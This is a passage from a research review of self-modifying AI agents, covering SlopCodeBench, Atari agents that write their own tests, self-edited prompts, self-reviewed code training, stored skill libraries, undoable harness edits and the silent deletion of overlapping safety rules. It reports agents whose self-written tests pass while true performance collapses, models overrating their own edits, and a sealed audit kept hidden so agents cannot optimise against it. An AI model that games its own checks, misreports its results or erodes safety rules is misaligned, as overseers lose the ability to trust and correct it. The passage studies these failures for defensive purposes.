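| Reject new vulnerabilities that Semgrep reports | 20.8% |
| Reject failed tests | 22.9% |
| Both of the above | 12.5% |
| Both, plus a limit on edit size and protection for security checks | 2.1% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted riskier rewrites, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 96 sequences per rule, so the scanner's result would be 20 sequences against 12 without a rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The two rules together also did no worse than no rule. It is safer to conclude that neither scanning nor testing reduced the hidden damage.

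The last rule did much better because it checked structure directly. A program listed security-critical code, such as functions that validate input or check permissions, and the rule rejected versions missing an important item. However, only 77% of requested changes went through under this rule, and the defect counts depend on the judgement of one language model.

### Does untidy code matter if models can still edit it?

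Human programmers dislike long functions and duplicate code partly because such code is hard to read and change. A language model may handle it better, and a stronger model may later clean it up. People can also work with untidy code. The widely used Transformers library has a separate implementation for each family of models, which gives it a verbosity of 45%, about the same as the average agent program.

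The benchmark's correctness data give this objection some support. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint, and only a weak correlation (0.167) between erosion and the next checkpoint's cost. Program length was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Comparisons between models also support the objection, since GPT-6 Sol has the highest erosion on Snorkel AI's leaderboard but the second-highest strict rate, after GPT-6 Astra.

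These results don't show that untidiness is harmless. The problems end after at most eight checkpoints, and the correlations cover only one checkpoint ahead, so they could miss damage that builds up slowly. The correlations may also mix easy and hard problems. A better experiment would start the same agent from either its own program or a tidy one that passes the same tests, then have it add the same features. SlopCodeBench never replaces the agent's code, so it can't separate the effect of untidy code from that of harder requirements.

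SlopCodeBench also doesn't test whether a stronger model can take over a weaker model's program, because the same model writes every version of a program. The newer models still struggle to extend even their own code, and the best meets all the new requirements at only 32% of checkpoints. Cleaning up the code would also not restore everything that earlier edits removed. A later model can see that a function is too long or that four routines are identical, but the current code may contain no sign of a validation check that an earlier edit deleted.

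## Agents that write their own tests: the Atari experiments

In SlopCodeBench, people wrote the tests and the agents never saw them. Agents that write their own tests lack this safeguard, since a wrong edit can pass a wrong test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used programs that play Atari video games to measure how far an agent's own test scores can drift from its real performance.

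Guo and colleagues cite earlier studies, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), that found models unreliable at correcting their own answers without informative feedback from outside. Running a program gives feedback that rereading an answer does not, so one might expect self-written tests to avoid this problem.

### The set-up

Each run starts with a weak game-playing program, called a policy, and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the policy, the tests, their results and any earlier feedback, then submits new versions of both files. As in SlopCodeBench, the harness stays the same, and each round starts from the previous round's files.

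The researchers recorded two scores. The self-score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the agent's own tests, usually as the share that pass. The true score is the policy's average game score over 30 hidden episodes. The agent never sees the true score, and that score doesn't affect which edits are kept. The hidden games also run under conditions that the agent can't observe, such as sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of making the new one.

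### High self-scores and poor play

Seven models first worked on five games with no protection against bad edits. All 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final policies scored below a random player.

| Game | Random player | Human reference | Final true scores | Final self-scores | Policies below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0 to 19.1 | 0.77 to 1.00 | 1 of 7 |
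| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21 to −16.2 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 6 of 7 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 0 to 310 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 3 of 7 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 to 110 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 of 7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 180 to 1,572 | 0.81 to 1.00 | 2 of 7 |

The count of 15 makes the results look slightly worse than they are, because six of these policies played Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21 and a random player already loses almost every point. Those six were useless, but hardly worse than random. The other nine were more serious failures. For example, GPT-5.5's final Seaquest policy scored zero points while its self-score was a perfect 1.00.

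A policy can pass its tests and still play badly if the tests check the wrong things. For example, a policy that loses every point could pass a test that only checks whether it returns a legal move.

Some of the gap probably comes from missing information rather than careless testing. An agent with no information about sticky actions can't easily test for them, so it might overrate its policy even if it tests carefully. The gap still matters because software in real use also encounters conditions its authors did not foresee.

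### Failing to find a good policy and failing to keep one

An agent can end up with a bad policy because it never found a good one, or because it found one and later overwrote it. Guo and colleagues distinguish these two failures, only the second of which is error accumulation.

In one unprotected Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent twice found a good policy and lost it. Its true score climbed to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 1.00 throughout, so it had no sign that the true score had dropped.

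### Remedies that rely on the agent's own tests

One remedy is to forbid edits that weaken the tests, such as deleting a failing test or lowering a threshold. But the agent can still add stricter tests for situations that rarely come up in play, and these don't protect the policy in the situations that come up often.

Another option is to require each new policy to beat a trivial baseline, which rules out tests that any program would pass. But such a baseline is far too low to protect progress. If it were a random player, the Breakout policy whose score had fallen from 17.6 to 7.5 would still pass, with more than four times the random score.

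Guo and colleagues also tried a gate based on the agent's own tests. If the gate rejects an edit, the harness restores both the previous policy and the previous tests. This is structured like a proper acceptance rule with rollback, and its only weakness is that the agent supplies the evidence.

### The sealed audit

Their own method, SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), adds an external check. The agent still writes tests and can use them for debugging, but a fixed audit decides whether to accept its edits. The audit uses hidden games that are separate from both the agent's tests and the final evaluation. One round works as follows:

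1. The harness checks that the new version is valid, and rejects it if not.
2. It runs the agent's new tests and logs the self-score, which does not affect the decision.
3. It plays the hidden games with the current policy and with the new one. Their average scores are b and c.
4. It works out how large a loss to tolerate: δ = max(δ_min, ρ·|b|), where δ_min is a fixed minimum and ρ is a share of the current score.
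5. It accepts the new version if c ≥ b − δ. Otherwise it keeps the old policy and the old tests.
6. It tells the agent only whether it accepted or rejected the edit.

Suppose the current policy scores 14.2, ρ is 10% and δ_min is 0.5 (values chosen here for illustration). The tolerated loss is then 1.42, and a new policy must score at least 12.78. The rule uses the absolute value of b because scores in games such as Pong can be negative.

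The tolerance keeps the audit from rejecting good edits that score slightly lower by chance, but it also lets small losses add up. Each accepted policy becomes the standard for the next one, so five edits that each lose 10% would all pass and lower the score from 14.2 to 8.4. SEAL is therefore better at blocking sudden damage than slow decline, and unlike acceptance rules with statistical guarantees, it sets no limit on the chance of a wrong decision. A simple way to stop the slow decline would be to compare each new policy with the best audit score so far instead of the latest one.

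The audit reveals as little as possible because an agent that knew its audit scores could optimise for them. To test whether this secrecy matters, Guo and colleagues also ran a version that showed the agent its scores after a rejection.

### Results in Breakout

Six of the models played Breakout under every condition, with three runs each. The table gives the average final true score.

| Model | No protection | No weaker tests | Must beat trivial baseline | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Audit with scores shown |
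|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Forbidding weaker tests led to a lower score than no protection for four of the six models, and so did requiring a win over a trivial baseline. The sealed audit led to a higher score than no protection for every model. The size of each gap is uncertain because scores varied a lot between runs. Half the difference between the best and worst of Doubao's three runs was 17.9 points without protection and 26.0 with the audit. The audit's advantage across all six models is more convincing than any one model's average.

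Showing the agent its audit scores lowered the result for five of the six models. The largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, came from the model with the most variable runs, so the evidence for hiding the scores from the agent is only suggestive.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison also did not hold the number of proposed edits equal across conditions, so some methods could have done better just by trying more often. They therefore ran a smaller pilot that gave every condition the same number of proposals. Each cell below gives the final true score, then how far it is below the run's best score.

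| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 (5.8 below best) | 16.4 (0.0) | 16.2 (1.4) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 (10.0) | 17.6 (0.1) | 20.8 (0.0) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 (2.3) | 1.6 (1.4) | 2.5 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (9.5) | 19.9 (0.6) | 22.0 (0.0) |
| Average | 7.7 (6.9) | 13.9 (0.5) | 15.4 (0.4) |

Agents in all three conditions found policies of similar quality during their runs. Adding the losses back to the final scores gives an average best score of 14.6 without protection, 14.4 with the self-test gate and 15.8 with the audit. The main difference is that the unprotected agents lost nearly half of their best score.

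The self-test gate with rollback achieved about four-fifths of the audit's gain, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it did very slightly better than the audit. In this pilot, most of the benefit came from having a gate and rollback at all, and the agents' own tests must have contained some useful information. In the larger Breakout comparison, however, the self-test gate averaged 9.6 across the five models that finished, about the same as the 9.8 without protection. The pilot is fairer because it equalises the proposals, but it covers only four models, so how well self-written tests work as a gate remains unsettled.

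Guo and colleagues also describe stronger models as more stable and weaker ones as more likely to overwrite useful strategies. The pilot gives little support for this. Without protection, GPT-5.5 fell 9.5 points from its best score of 17.0, a larger proportional drop than DeepSeek-V4-Flash had.

### An edit that the audit misjudged

In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the audit accepted two early versions of the policy and rejected all 19 that followed. The rejected versions scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit, compared with 12.7 and 14.2 for the accepted ones, so the audit probably prevented a lot of damage.

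But one of the two acceptances was a mistake. The second accepted version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. This version replaced the better policy, and every later candidate was compared with its audit score. The run's true score stayed at 13.8, not far above the unprotected run's 12.2. An archive would have preserved the better policy, but the audit would still have ranked it second. A larger set of hidden games, or games closer to the real conditions, would make such errors rarer.

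An audit also can't supply the agent with a good policy. In Pong, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 finished at −21 with and without the audit. Still, across the 12 comparisons outside Breakout, the audit raised the final score in nine, lowered it in one and made no difference in the two Pong runs. The largest improvement was in Ms. Pac-Man, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 204 to 1,092. The audit measured only game scores, so an agent with safety rules would need a separate audit for those rules.

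### A limit on what the agent's own evidence can reveal

Guo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any acceptance rule based only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a harmless edit, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV, or total variation distance, measures how different the visible evidence looks for harmless and harmful edits. A value of 0 means the evidence looks the same in both cases, and a value of 1 means it always separates them. Formally, TV is the largest difference, over all observable events, between an event's probability under a harmless edit and its probability under a harmful one.

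A rule accepts an edit when the evidence falls within some set of outcomes. This happens with probability 1 − α for harmless edits and β for harmful ones. By the definition of TV, these two probabilities can't differ by more than TV, so 1 − α − β ≤ TV.

Suppose that all of an agent's tests pass for 95% of harmless edits and 75% of harmful ones, and that the rule has no other evidence. TV is then 0.2. A rule that accepts every edit whose tests pass would wrongly reject 5% of the harmless edits and wrongly accept 75% of the harmful ones, for a total of 80%. No rule using the same evidence can get the total below 80%, so at least one of the two error rates must be 40% or more. Tossing a coin gives a total of 100%, so the tests are only a little better than chance.

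Self-written tests can still be useful, since good ones could push TV close to 1, where the limit would hardly matter. But the limit does mean that asking an agent to think harder about weak evidence can't make up for the weakness. An external audit helps only if its results differ between harmful and harmless edits.

### Models that judge their own prompts

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) used no outside scores. Each of six language models started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations it designed, and then either committed the draft or declared that no further change would help. Each model had nine runs. In three it could do whatever it liked, in three its task was to make itself happier, and in three to make itself better. Nearly all runs had a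 limit of 20 rounds.

Stroganov then checked some of the committed edits from the runs where the task was to improve. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. The last column leaves out the first prompt of each run because it was compared only with an empty prompt.

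| Model | Runs it chose to stop | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per round | Later edits: better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 14.1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 18.4 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 5.0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 2.7 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | 5.3 | Not tested |
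| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 2.8 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

GPT-4o almost never stopped making changes. Stroganov let one of its runs continue for 101 rounds, and it was still editing at the end. It described one edit as a "remarkable evolution", but the edit mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". GPT-5.1's later edits did harm twice as often as they helped. Its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the older prompt produced.

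Even the first prompt was a gamble. Across the models, it beat the empty prompt in nine of 16 comparisons and lost in five.

Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found none that gave random variation as a possible reason for a test result.

The two Claude models stopped early, so they had little chance to accumulate errors. This left only six comparisons of later edits to check, too few to prove that the models judged their edits well. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It reported no loss of ability, but it relied only on its own tests, the kind of evidence that misled the Atari agents.

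These results need more caution than the Atari ones because no external benchmark supports them and the judge was always the model under study. GPT-4o's verdict changed every time the answers swapped places, which would also happen if it favoured one position, so its edits may have had effects it could not detect. With three runs per condition, the stopping rates are rough estimates, but the difference between the Claude models and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

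### Training on self-reviewed code

A model can also review its own code and train on what it approves, so that mistakes enter its weights. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran this loop for five rounds with four small code models in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*. In each round, each model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those.

Song and colleagues compared using no filter, using simple external filters, and having the model filter its own programs. The external filters checked either that a program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. When the model did the filtering, it kept roughly the quarter of its programs that it rated best, based either on how predictable the code was to it or on whether it was more likely to call the code "good" or "bad". The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises.

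| Model | Before training | No filter | Best external filter | Best self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model lost more than a third of its score under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external verification, but their results don't show that external filters work better than self-review. The "good or bad" self-filter came out ahead on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. The external filters were also weak, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter raised the share of selected programs that passed an execution check from 33.4% to 89.8%, but the model lost about three-quarters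 of its HumanEval+ score.

Some of the losses were also sudden. Without a filter, SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round of training, then only to 7.3% over the next four. On MBPP+, another set of short exercises, the decline looked more like accumulation, with scores of 29.4%, 17.2%, 10.9%, 7.4%, 0.8% and 1.9%.

Unlike even the self-test gate in the Atari experiments, this loop had no step that compared the new version with the old one. Its filters only chose which programs to train on, so a retrained model replaced its predecessor even when it was worse. Saving the old weights and restoring them after a bad round would have been possible, but it would have undone everything the model learned in that round, not just the faulty part.

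Song and colleagues also prove when self-review stops having any effect. Suppose that, for a given task, the model approves everything it is likely to write with the same probability κ. If it writes a program c with probability p(c), the probability of c among the approved programs is

κ·p(c)/κ = p(c)

The approved programs then have the same distribution as the unfiltered ones, so training on them is the same as training with no review. The paper argues that this happened with the "good or bad" filter, but the filter's fairly strong HumanEval+ results make that doubtful. The filter kept exactly a quarter of the programs in every round, so its acceptance rate could not show whether the model had become less critical.

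## Faulty skills that agents store and reuse

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a certain kind of task. It has a short description, a longer body of text and sometimes code. Many agents write their own skills. After finishing a task, the agent turns the record of what it did into a skill, stores it in a skill library, and loads it when a later task seems to need it. The library is part of the harness, so an agent modifies itself when it adds a skill.

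Suppose an agent has to merge two versions of a program that conflict. It keeps the newer version of every file, which happens to be right this time. It might then store this skill:

```
name: resolve-merge-conflict
description: Use when git reports conflicting changes.
steps: Keep the newer version of each file, then commit.
```

On a later task, the skill could make the agent throw away someone's work.

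Even a skill library that improves average performance breaks some tasks. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on office tasks, using three combinations of model and harness, each with several libraries. Across 18 comparisons, the libraries repaired 553 task outcomes and broke 324, and every library broke at least one. Some of these changes are noise, since each agent attempted each task only once per condition.

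A skill can affect an agent that never opens it, because the descriptions of all skills usually stay in the agent's prompt. Tank and Nama traced 81 breakages on questions about financial documents. In 14 of them, the agent had opened no skill, and the descriptions alone seem to have changed its behaviour.

### Harm alone and harm in combination

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied what happens when an agent keeps adding skills for several rounds. If M(r) is the library after round r and S(r) is the set of skills written in that round, then

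M(r) = M(r−1) ∪ G(S(r))

G is the check that new skills must pass to enter the library. Many systems have no check and add every new skill. The agent writes the new skills S(r) with the old library M(r−1) in its prompt, so a fault in an old skill can carry over into a new one.

A skill is harmful on its own if adding it to the library lowers the agent's success rate. Skills that are harmless individually can still be harmful together. For example, an agent might use one skill that saves results to a temporary folder and another that empties all temporary folders before finishing. Testing each skill separately would not reveal the problem.

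### The point where more skills stop helping

The experiment tested an agent using the language model Hy3 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks. Over five rounds, the agent attempted the same 50 tasks and wrote skills from its attempts. With three general skills written by hand, it solved 46% of the tasks. The table compares a library that admits every new skill with a library that checks each skill first.

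| Round | Skills without checks | Tasks solved | Skills with checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without checks, the agent's score peaked at 105 skills and then fell by 12 points, or six of the 50 tasks. The peak's position is approximate, because the scores at 68 and 105 skills differ by one task and the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide. All the scores are also biased upward, because the agent wrote its skills from the same 50 tasks used to test it.

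The loss was largest on the hardest tasks, where the unchecked agent's score fell from 53% in round 2 to 35% in round 5. That drop is only three of 17 tasks, but it is consistent with a result on easier ones. On 200 short exercises that each required a single shell command, the full unchecked library of 179 skills still helped. The agent scored 65.5% with it, compared with 57.5% with the handwritten skills and 69.0% with the 37 checked skills.

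### Too many skills or faulty ones?

A large library could lower performance even if every skill in it were correct. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of such libraries, describes an experiment in which accuracy in choosing the right skill fell from 92% with 64 skills to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. According to the survey, the library size at which accuracy drops depends on the retrieval method and on how much the skills overlap. But Shang and colleagues' agent began to decline in a similar range of sizes.

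In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) isolated this effect by keeping the tasks and their relevant skills the same and adding 1,000 irrelevant skills. The share of relevant skills that the agent loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, a drop that did not depend on any skill being faulty. When the agent chose its skills in a separate step before starting, the share stayed at 73.9%. Hiding the irrelevant descriptions also largely solved the problem.

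Shang and colleagues put all the skills in the agent's prompt, so the agent couldn't fail to load one, but it could still lose track of the useful advice among the rest. Better evidence for faulty skills comes from a run in which new skills had to pass the individual checks but not the test for harmful combinations. That run ended with 58 skills instead of 37 and scored 64% instead of 72%. Conflicts between skills could plausibly explain the lower score, because a library of 58 is small enough that size alone should matter little. However, the difference is only four tasks.

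### Why deleting a bad skill restores so little

Once other skills derive from a faulty one, deleting the original leaves the fault in place:

1. The agent stores the skill about merge conflicts.
2. In the next round, it writes a skill for rebasing, a related way to combine changes, with the first skill in its prompt. The new skill repeats the advice to keep the newer version.
3. A person finds the first skill and deletes it.
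4. The agent still follows the advice whenever it rebases, and can copy it into further skills.

Shang and colleagues report a similar case. In round 4, their agent derived two new skills, for merging and rebasing, from a round 3 skill about git conflicts. After the researchers deleted the original skill, the two derived from it remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks.

The score for the whole library fell by 12.3 points between rounds 3 and 5. Deleting the eight skills identified as sources of harm recovered 1.7 of those points, and also deleting the skills descended from them brought the total recovered to 6.7. The traced skills did not account for the other 5.6.

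A difference of 1.7 points is about one task in 50, so it could be noise. Deleting the descendants also made the library smaller, which might have helped by itself. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen skills, as a comparison, would separate the two effects. Few people could delete the descendants, because skill libraries don't usually record which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one. Even that record would be a rough guide, because if the agent has the whole library in its prompt, every later skill counts as a possible descendant, including the good ones.

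If someone has kept a copy of the library, restoring the 105 skills of round 3 should bring the score back to 62%, so Shang and colleagues go too far in calling the damage irreversible. Restoring the copy would remove all 74 skills added since, and the faulty sources from rounds 1 to 3 would remain and could influence the next round. The result is better read as a limit on removing faults one by one.

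### Checking skills before they enter the library

In the version with checks, a new skill first goes into a store that the agent can't see. It has to pass three tests to leave it:

- A program checks that the skill has the required parts.
- The agent attempts a separate set of 14 tasks with and without the skill, and its success rate must not fall.
- A language model looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.

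A further step checks for harmful combinations of skills. It starts with no skills and repeatedly adds the one that raises the success rate most, until no remaining skill helps. The agent gets only the chosen skills.

The run with all the checks ended at 72%. Without the trial on separate tasks it ended at 62%, without the language model's review at 68%, and without the format check at 70%. The last two differences amount to one or two tasks, so only the trial and the selection of combinations had effects large enough to take seriously. Both measure what the agent does with a skill instead of judging its text. The agent that attempts the tasks is itself a language model, so both take more computation than Shang and colleagues suggest when they describe the trials as needing no calls to a language model.

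The checked library also helped on 25 tasks that weren't used to write or check the skills. Hy3's success rate rose from 32% to 44%, and four other models gained between 8 and 16 points from the same skills. Shang and colleagues don't give a score for the unchecked library on these tasks, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed to the gain.

*SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write and revise skills over a series of tasks, reports that small libraries of well-revised skills worked better than many separate entries, and that incorrect early skills did lasting harm to performance.

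### When a stored error dies out

A fault that agents copy from one skill to another can persist after the original faulty skill is removed. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) added eight faulty skills to a library of 232 sound ones, then removed the faulty ones after the first round. Their coding agents wrote a new skill for each task, using the five stored skills that best matched the task as examples. Over the next five rounds, the fault almost disappeared with some models and spread with others.

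Wu and colleagues describe this with a branching process, a model also used for epidemics. Each faulty skill leaves some number of faulty copies in the next round, and the average of that number is the reproduction number:

ρ = c × q × φ

- c is the probability that the agent reproduces the fault when it retrieves a faulty skill.
- q is the average number of times per round that the agent retrieves the skill.
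- φ is the share of newly written skills that enter the next round's library.

If the library starts with Z faulty skills, the expected number after t rounds is Z × ρ^t. The fault dies out if ρ is below 1 and can persist if ρ is above 1.

The number of faulty skills depends heavily on q, as two faults with c = 0.5 and φ = 0.8 (illustrative numbers) show. The first is in a skill for an unusual file format, which the agent retrieves twice per round, so ρ = 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. The second is in a general skill for running tests, which it retrieves three times per round, so ρ = 1.2. If there are ten faulty skills at the start, the expected number after 20 rounds is 0.1 in the first case and 383 in the second, unless the library fills up first.

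A faulty skill with a reproduction number above 1 can still die out, because its early copies may disappear by chance. If the number of new copies each copy produces follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, a single faulty skill with ρ = 1.2 dies out 69% of the time. Ten independent ones all die out only 2% of the time. A fault is therefore much easier to eliminate while it is rare.

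Wu and colleagues estimated the three factors for six models and compared the predicted ρ with the observed results. The last column gives the average growth per round in the share of tasks that led to a new faulty skill.

| Model | c | q | φ | Predicted ρ | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.145 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.035 |
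| Devstral-Small-2 | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.983 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.871 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.457 |

All six predictions are above 1, yet the fault declined with four of the models. The main reason is that Wu and colleagues measured q for one faulty skill at a time, whereas in the real runs many faulty skills competed for the same five places in the prompt. This competition affected DeepSeek-V4-Pro most because it wrote narrow skills, and its copies mostly competed with each other. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general skills that matched many tasks, and the share of its tasks that produced a new faulty skill rose from 34.6% to 68%.

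The formula is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows why a high copy rate isn't enough for a fault to spread. It also shows why a check before admission is so effective, since a skill that the agent can't retrieve has a q of zero and leaves no copies. Accidental faults would probably spread less than these planted ones, which the researchers designed to be copied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the fault in 41.8% of tasks with the features that encouraged copying and in 11.1% without them.

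### EvoUndo: edits that help but can't be undone

Other edits to a harness can be hard to reverse even if nothing derives from them. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, tested whether a language model that improves a harness can also write a program that undoes the change. The following undo looks correct:

```python
old = config.get("timeout")   # save the old value
config["timeout"] = 60        # the edit
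config["timeout"] = old       # the undo
```

The undo works if the harness already had a timeout setting. If it had none, the undo leaves behind an empty setting, which could crash the harness when it next reads the timeout. A correct undo would delete the setting in that case.

Sah and colleagues therefore ran each edit and its undo from many different starting states and compared the result with the state before the edit. The undo had to work in all ten states used for feedback and in at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden groups. They gave gpt-oss-120b 600 tasks and one attempt at each:

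- 281 edits improved the harness and passed the recovery test.
- 197 improved it but failed the recovery test.
- 122 did not achieve the improvement.

About 41% of the edits that helped were not safe to undo, and a rule based only on performance would have accepted all of them. These failures occurred in 75 of the 100 tasks on middleware but in none of the 100 tasks on simple settings. Middleware is a chain of small programs that each request passes through in order, so undoing an edit requires putting every part back in the right position.

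The model then had up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 undo programs, but could not change the edits themselves. It recovered none of them with any of four kinds of feedback on what had gone wrong. It recovered six by writing a new undo program from scratch without feedback.

The model was able to use feedback. In a separate test with 120 undo programs that the researchers had deliberately damaged, it repaired 114 after receiving feedback on the type of fault. All of those faults could be fixed with the commands available to the model, but most of the 197 natural failures did not seem to be fixable that way. The commands could restore settings, prompts, tools and request routing, but not files, network connections or the order of the middleware, and asking the model to try again could not add the missing commands. A fixed algorithm with full information about the states could solve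 only 48 of the 197 with the same commands.

For the 48 that did have a solution, the feedback was too vague. It named the kind of fault and the part of the harness, but not which item was still wrong. Sah and colleagues then tested more precise feedback and a larger set of commands:

| Feedback | Original commands | Extended commands |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault only | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |
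| Exact location and remaining differences | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

All 38 recoveries in the lower left cell were among the 48 solvable cases. Extending the commands helped far more. With the extended commands, precise feedback made gpt-oss-120b slightly worse, but the effect may be specific to that model, since it did not appear in a smaller test with Qwen3.8-27B.

The recovery rate of 180 in 197 is probably too high. On 300 new tasks, testing each undo program from more starting states cut wrongful approvals from 16.8% to zero, but the success rate of the repairs also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%. Some of the rejected programs were good enough and failed only because the test required a perfect result.

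### Restoring a file and restoring an agent

The alternative is to save the old version and restore it, which works for a prompt. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) edited the prompt of an airline customer-service agent and then restored the saved original. The restored agent had the same outcome as before on 95% of 20 test tasks, which matches the agreement between two runs of the unchanged agent. They also had a language model write three undos without seeing the old prompt. The resulting agents agreed with the original on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks. Because the three undos were close variants of one another, these results show that a rewritten undo can fail but not how often it does.

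Most harnesses consist of more than one file. An edit may also start a background process, open a connection or register a function that runs when a certain event happens, and restoring the source file doesn't undo any of these. The agent's stored notes and skills may still contain lessons it learned while the edit was in place, such as how to use a tool that no longer exists.

A copy of the entire state would cover all of this, but restoring it also erases every good change made since. Sah and colleagues tested this by making an edit, then a second, valid edit, and undoing only the first. Restoring the full copy failed in all 300 cases because it removed the second edit too. Saving only the values the first edit changed worked in all 300 cases when the second edit changed a different part of the harness, but in only 159 when both edits changed the same part. EvoUndo's generated programs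 worked in 243 and 131 cases, respectively, and solved none that the saved values did not. Generated undo programs are therefore a fallback for states that nobody can save directly, though Sah and colleagues did not show that the programs work better there.

Rolling back an edit does not undo what the agent did while the edit was live. Wang and Qi deployed three prompt edits that had passed their acceptance rule and ran each on 50 tasks. The edits changed the outcome of about 25% of tasks, compared with 8% between two runs of the unchanged agent, so about 17% changed because of the edits. Across the three edits, 18 outcomes went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average score gave no reason to roll back. Outside a simulation, some customers could already have received a wrong refund or lost a booking.

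## How score-based acceptance removes overlapping safety rules

An edit can delete a safety rule without changing an agent's average score, most easily when two rules prevent the same harm. While one of them still works, deleting the other changes nothing that a test can detect, so acceptance depends on task success alone. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) calls such an edit a masked deletion and measures how readily different acceptance rules let it through.

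### Four rules against one harm

Their main example is an assistant that keeps notes of users' login details for various apps. In some tasks, the note for an app holds another user's working password. Four rules in the harness guard against its misuse:

- Owner label: each note begins with the name of the user it belongs to.
- Match check: the assistant looks up the requester's own credentials and uses a noted one only if it matches.
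- Account check: after logging in, the assistant confirms that the account is the requester's.
- Warning: the assistant must use only the requester's credentials and never act on another person's account.

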